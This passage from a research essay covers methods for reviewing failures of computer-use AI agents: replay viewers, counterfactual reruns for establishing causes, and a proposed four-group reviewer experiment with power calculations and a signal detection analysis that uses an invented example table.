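The harness has to save the exact image it sent to the model, at the size it was sent, and link each action to that image. If the model returned several actions at once, they all share one screenshot, and the viewer should show this. The images may contain private information, so keeping them longer creates a security risk.

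*EgoUseBench* applies a similar idea to automated review. A language model diagnoses failed runs using the requests and images the agent received, the agent's responses and the state of the website. The model receives the reference answer separately from the evidence the agent had at each step, which makes it harder to mistake information only the reviewer has for information that was available to the agent.

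*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) used a less careful procedure for human review of its mobile agents. The reviewers saw screenshots chosen because they stood out, along with the verdict of the program that checked the task, and then gave each failure exactly one label. That selection could easily omit a dull screenshot that the agent acted on. Each run had only one reviewer, so the study can't show whether a second would have agreed.

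A screenshot can also show less than the agent received, because some agents read a page's text as well as its image. For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues sometimes had to take new screenshots by hand because the agent had cited text further down the page or had captured the picture before the page loaded. A viewer for an agent that reads page text would have to show that text as part of the input.

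Giving people more material doesn't guarantee that they will look at it. In the same study, some participants left screenshots unopened when several supported one piece of information. A replay viewer would therefore do better to show the paired pictures only at disputed steps than at every step.

### Cuts that leave a visible gap

A viewer that removes waiting time should leave a labelled gap, such as "6.0 s removed: model computing; page changed after 4.5 s". Steel's divider for long pauses is similar, but Steel keeps the waiting time in the video.

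ARE has a better rule for what to skip. When an agent asks to wait, the simulation stops running in real time and jumps to the next event, even if the agent had no part in it. A replay viewer could likewise cut a stretch only when the agent, the user and the page are all inactive, so the opening of a dialog would stay in the video. But this rule would save almost no time on a page that never stops moving.

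A labelled gap, like the speed labels that Hüttner and colleagues tested, may correct reviewers' beliefs about time without changing how the act looks.

### Do warnings or structured questions help?

None of the studies of agent review described here tested a warning about playback speed or framing. A warning takes almost no work to add, but a viewer's makers shouldn't rely on it, because the results from simulated trials were inconclusive.

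There is somewhat more evidence on structured review. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built an automated checker that separately scores how well the agent carried out the task and whether the user got the intended result. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login wall can earn full marks for execution and still fail on the result. The execution score is reduced for avoidable mistakes, such as choosing the wrong item, but not for factors beyond the agent's control, such as a product being out of stock.

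A human reviewer could use the same separation. The published examples of uncontrollable factors don't include a page that changes between the screenshot and the click, so a review form would have to add that case.

Rosset and colleagues also write the scoring criteria from the task alone, before giving the checker the run. When one model call both wrote the criteria and scored the run, the criteria tended to be tailored to whatever the agent had done. People may also tailor their criteria this way, which is a good reason to set the questions before anyone watches the replay.

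To compare the checker with people, the researchers had at least two outside annotators judge each of 106 runs. The annotators first judged without the checker's findings, then saw its verdict and scores and could revise their answers. They changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. Their agreement with the checker rose from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.63.

Rosset and colleagues attribute the revisions to failures that the annotators had missed. This is plausible, but the annotators saw the checker's verdict along with the evidence, so some may have deferred to it. No comparison group took a second look without the checker's findings. When nearly all revisions go in one direction, people may have become better at spotting failures or more willing to call something a failure.

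A replay viewer could also make reviewers write down the facts before judging. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), 30 people compared videos of agents trying to undo harm, such as a spam email sent by mistake. Before choosing between two agents, each person had to describe what each agent had completed, leaving out failed attempts. This seems a sensible habit for post-mortems, but everyone received the same instructions, so the study doesn't show that the writing improved their judgments.

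Reviewers can also divide responsibility among several causes instead of choosing one. In *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026), four volunteers distributed probabilities across three types of error: misperceiving the screen, choosing the wrong place to act, and faulty reasoning. All three are the agent's errors, even though the research was about improving interfaces. A form for judging cause would also need options for problems with the page and the instruction.

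It should also allow "not enough evidence". *EgoUseBench* left 242 of its 1,505 failures, or 16%, without an error label.

### Finding runs with known causes

An experiment can score judgments about what caused a failure only if the researchers know the cause. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) offers a way to establish it, using agents that do simulated office work for an online shop, such as issuing refunds, by calling functions. The researchers restore a failed run to the point just before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with a different one, and let the agent continue five times. As a placebo, they also let it continue five times from its original action. They measure the replacement's effect as the difference between the two success rates, so that it gets no credit for failures the agent would have corrected on a second try.

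Some runs turn out differently each time, which makes them poor test material. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent succeeded in at most one of five placebo continuations, and a success only if it succeeded in at least four. This left 103 of 143 candidate runs. Runs selected this way are clearer than the ones reviewers usually face, so an experiment that uses them may underestimate how difficult reviewers find the task.

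To test replay viewers, researchers would change the page or the instruction as well as the action. If a failure disappears when the dialog stays shut but persists in the placebo continuations, the page made a difference. Five continuations of each kind are enough only when the results differ sharply. Five successes against none would rarely happen by chance, but four against one easily could, so borderline runs need more continuations.

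Changing the instruction is harder because, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out, editing what an agent has been told doesn't undo what it has already done. If it has followed the old instruction for ten steps, the page no longer matches the new one. The rerun has to start before the agent first acted on the old instruction, which often means starting from the beginning.

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) avoids complete reruns because they are expensive and later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. It holds the earlier steps fixed and edits only the model's input at one decision. This method would suit an instruction that arrives late in a run. To test the original instruction, researchers would have to repeat the whole run many times with each version and compare the failure rates.

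They would also have to check that the restored run matches the original. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test with simulated tool failures, the final score was the same in all 24 states, even where the restored copies had taken a different path, so checking only the outcome would have missed those differences. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) also separates whether a reconstructed run is fit for analysis from whether a diagnosis is accurate.

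Reruns can establish what made a difference, but not whether a click was deliberate. To establish that, researchers could make pairs of runs that look nearly the same on video. Both runs end with a click on the same button in a dialog, but the dialog opens just before the agent's screenshot in the first run and just after it in the second. The agent can't have chosen the button deliberately in the second run, because it hadn't seen the dialog. In the first, the click counts as deliberate only if the agent's earlier text mentions the click's effect. If it doesn't, the researchers should drop the pair, because they wouldn't know whether that click was deliberate.

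The timing needs care because a model may take longer on one attempt than on another. ARE can schedule an event relative to another event instead of at a fixed time. An experiment with screen-based agents would need to do the same, so that the dialog always opens before or after the screenshot, as intended.

### An experiment with four groups

The experiment would randomly assign reviewers to four groups. Reviewers would either step through the disputed stretch or watch it in real time, and would see either a zoomed view that follows the cursor or the full screen.

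All four groups should see the same stretch of each run, ideally for the same length of time. Neither study of elite referees achieved both. Stepping lets people linger, so the researchers should either set one time limit for everyone or record how long each person looks. They should also include runs where the important page event happens outside the zoomed area.

After each run, reviewers would answer questions in a fixed order:

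- What went wrong, in your own words?
- Did the agent mean to click there, and did it mean to bring about the result?
- How would you divide 100 points of responsibility for the result among the agent, the page and the instruction?
- Would the result have been different if the page had behaved differently, or if the instruction had?

The first answer measures whether people find the errors, which a safeguard might make harder to find. The last question is included because several things can each be necessary for a failure, while points have to add up to 100. The points question leaves out the harness, so some reviewers will blame the agent for the harness's faults. Researchers could add the harness as a fourth party, but this would make the form more complicated.

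Smaller effects take more reviewers to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance threshold, a study needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3², or roughly 175, reviewers in each group. With twelve in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.2 standard deviations or more.

Four groups of 175 make 700 people. To estimate the overall effect of stepping, the researchers can combine the zoomed and full-screen groups, which lets them detect a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations. An interaction is harder to detect. For example, stepping might raise ratings of deliberateness more when the view is zoomed. With 700 people, the effects of stepping in the two views would have to differ by about 0.42 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.3 would take about 350 people per group,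 or 1,400 in total.

The number of runs matters as much as the number of reviewers, as the studies based on a single tackle or a single assault showed. Each reviewer might judge 16 runs drawn at random from a pool of 48. If candidate runs passed the stability check at the rate Canale and Soulis found, the researchers would need about 67 candidates to fill that pool. At two minutes per run, 700 reviewers would together spend about 370 hours.

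### Separating bias from discrimination

If stepping and zooming make reviewers say "deliberate" more often, they may have become better at recognizing deliberate acts, or they may just be more willing to call any act deliberate. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, distinguishes these possibilities with two rates. The hit rate H is the share of deliberate acts that reviewers call deliberate. The false-alarm rate F is the share of other acts that they call deliberate.

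The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Two measures follow:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F). Higher values mean that reviewers are better at telling the two kinds of act apart.
- Criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2. Negative values mean that reviewers lean towards saying "deliberate".

The numbers in this table are invented.

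| Display | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real time, full screen | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Stepped and zoomed | 90% | 55% | 1.16 | −0.70 |
| Stepped and zoomed, with a warning | 65% | 24% | 1.09 | 0.16 |
| Stepped and zoomed, with the agent's screenshot | 80% | 15% | 1.88 | 0.10 |

Between the first two rows, sensitivity barely changes, but the criterion shifts a lot. Reviewers correctly identify 10 more of every 100 deliberate acts, but they also misjudge as deliberate 15 more of every 100 acts that were not. If the test contained equal numbers of deliberate and non-deliberate acts, overall accuracy would barely reflect this shift, falling only from 70% to 67.5%.

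The invented warning cuts false accusations from 55% to 24%, but it also raises the share of deliberate acts that reviewers miss from 10% to 35%. Reviewers are no better at telling the cases apart than they were with the plain display. A safeguard like this lowers all blame and would excuse real faults. The agent's screenshot raises d′ because it gives reviewers information that separates the two kinds of act.

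The points for responsibility allow a similar check. Suppose reviewers give the agent an average of 70 points when the agent caused the failure and 40 when the page did. If zooming raises these to 80 and 50, the agent gets more blame in both cases but the gap stays at 30 points, whereas a useful safeguard would widen it.

Each reviewer judges only eight acts of each kind, so some will score 0% or 100%, where z is infinite. Instead of calculating d′ for each person, the researchers would do better to fit one statistical model to all the answers, allowing for differences between reviewers and between runs. They should also choose the model and the main comparisons before collecting data, because comparing four groups on several questions makes it more likely that some difference will appear by chance.
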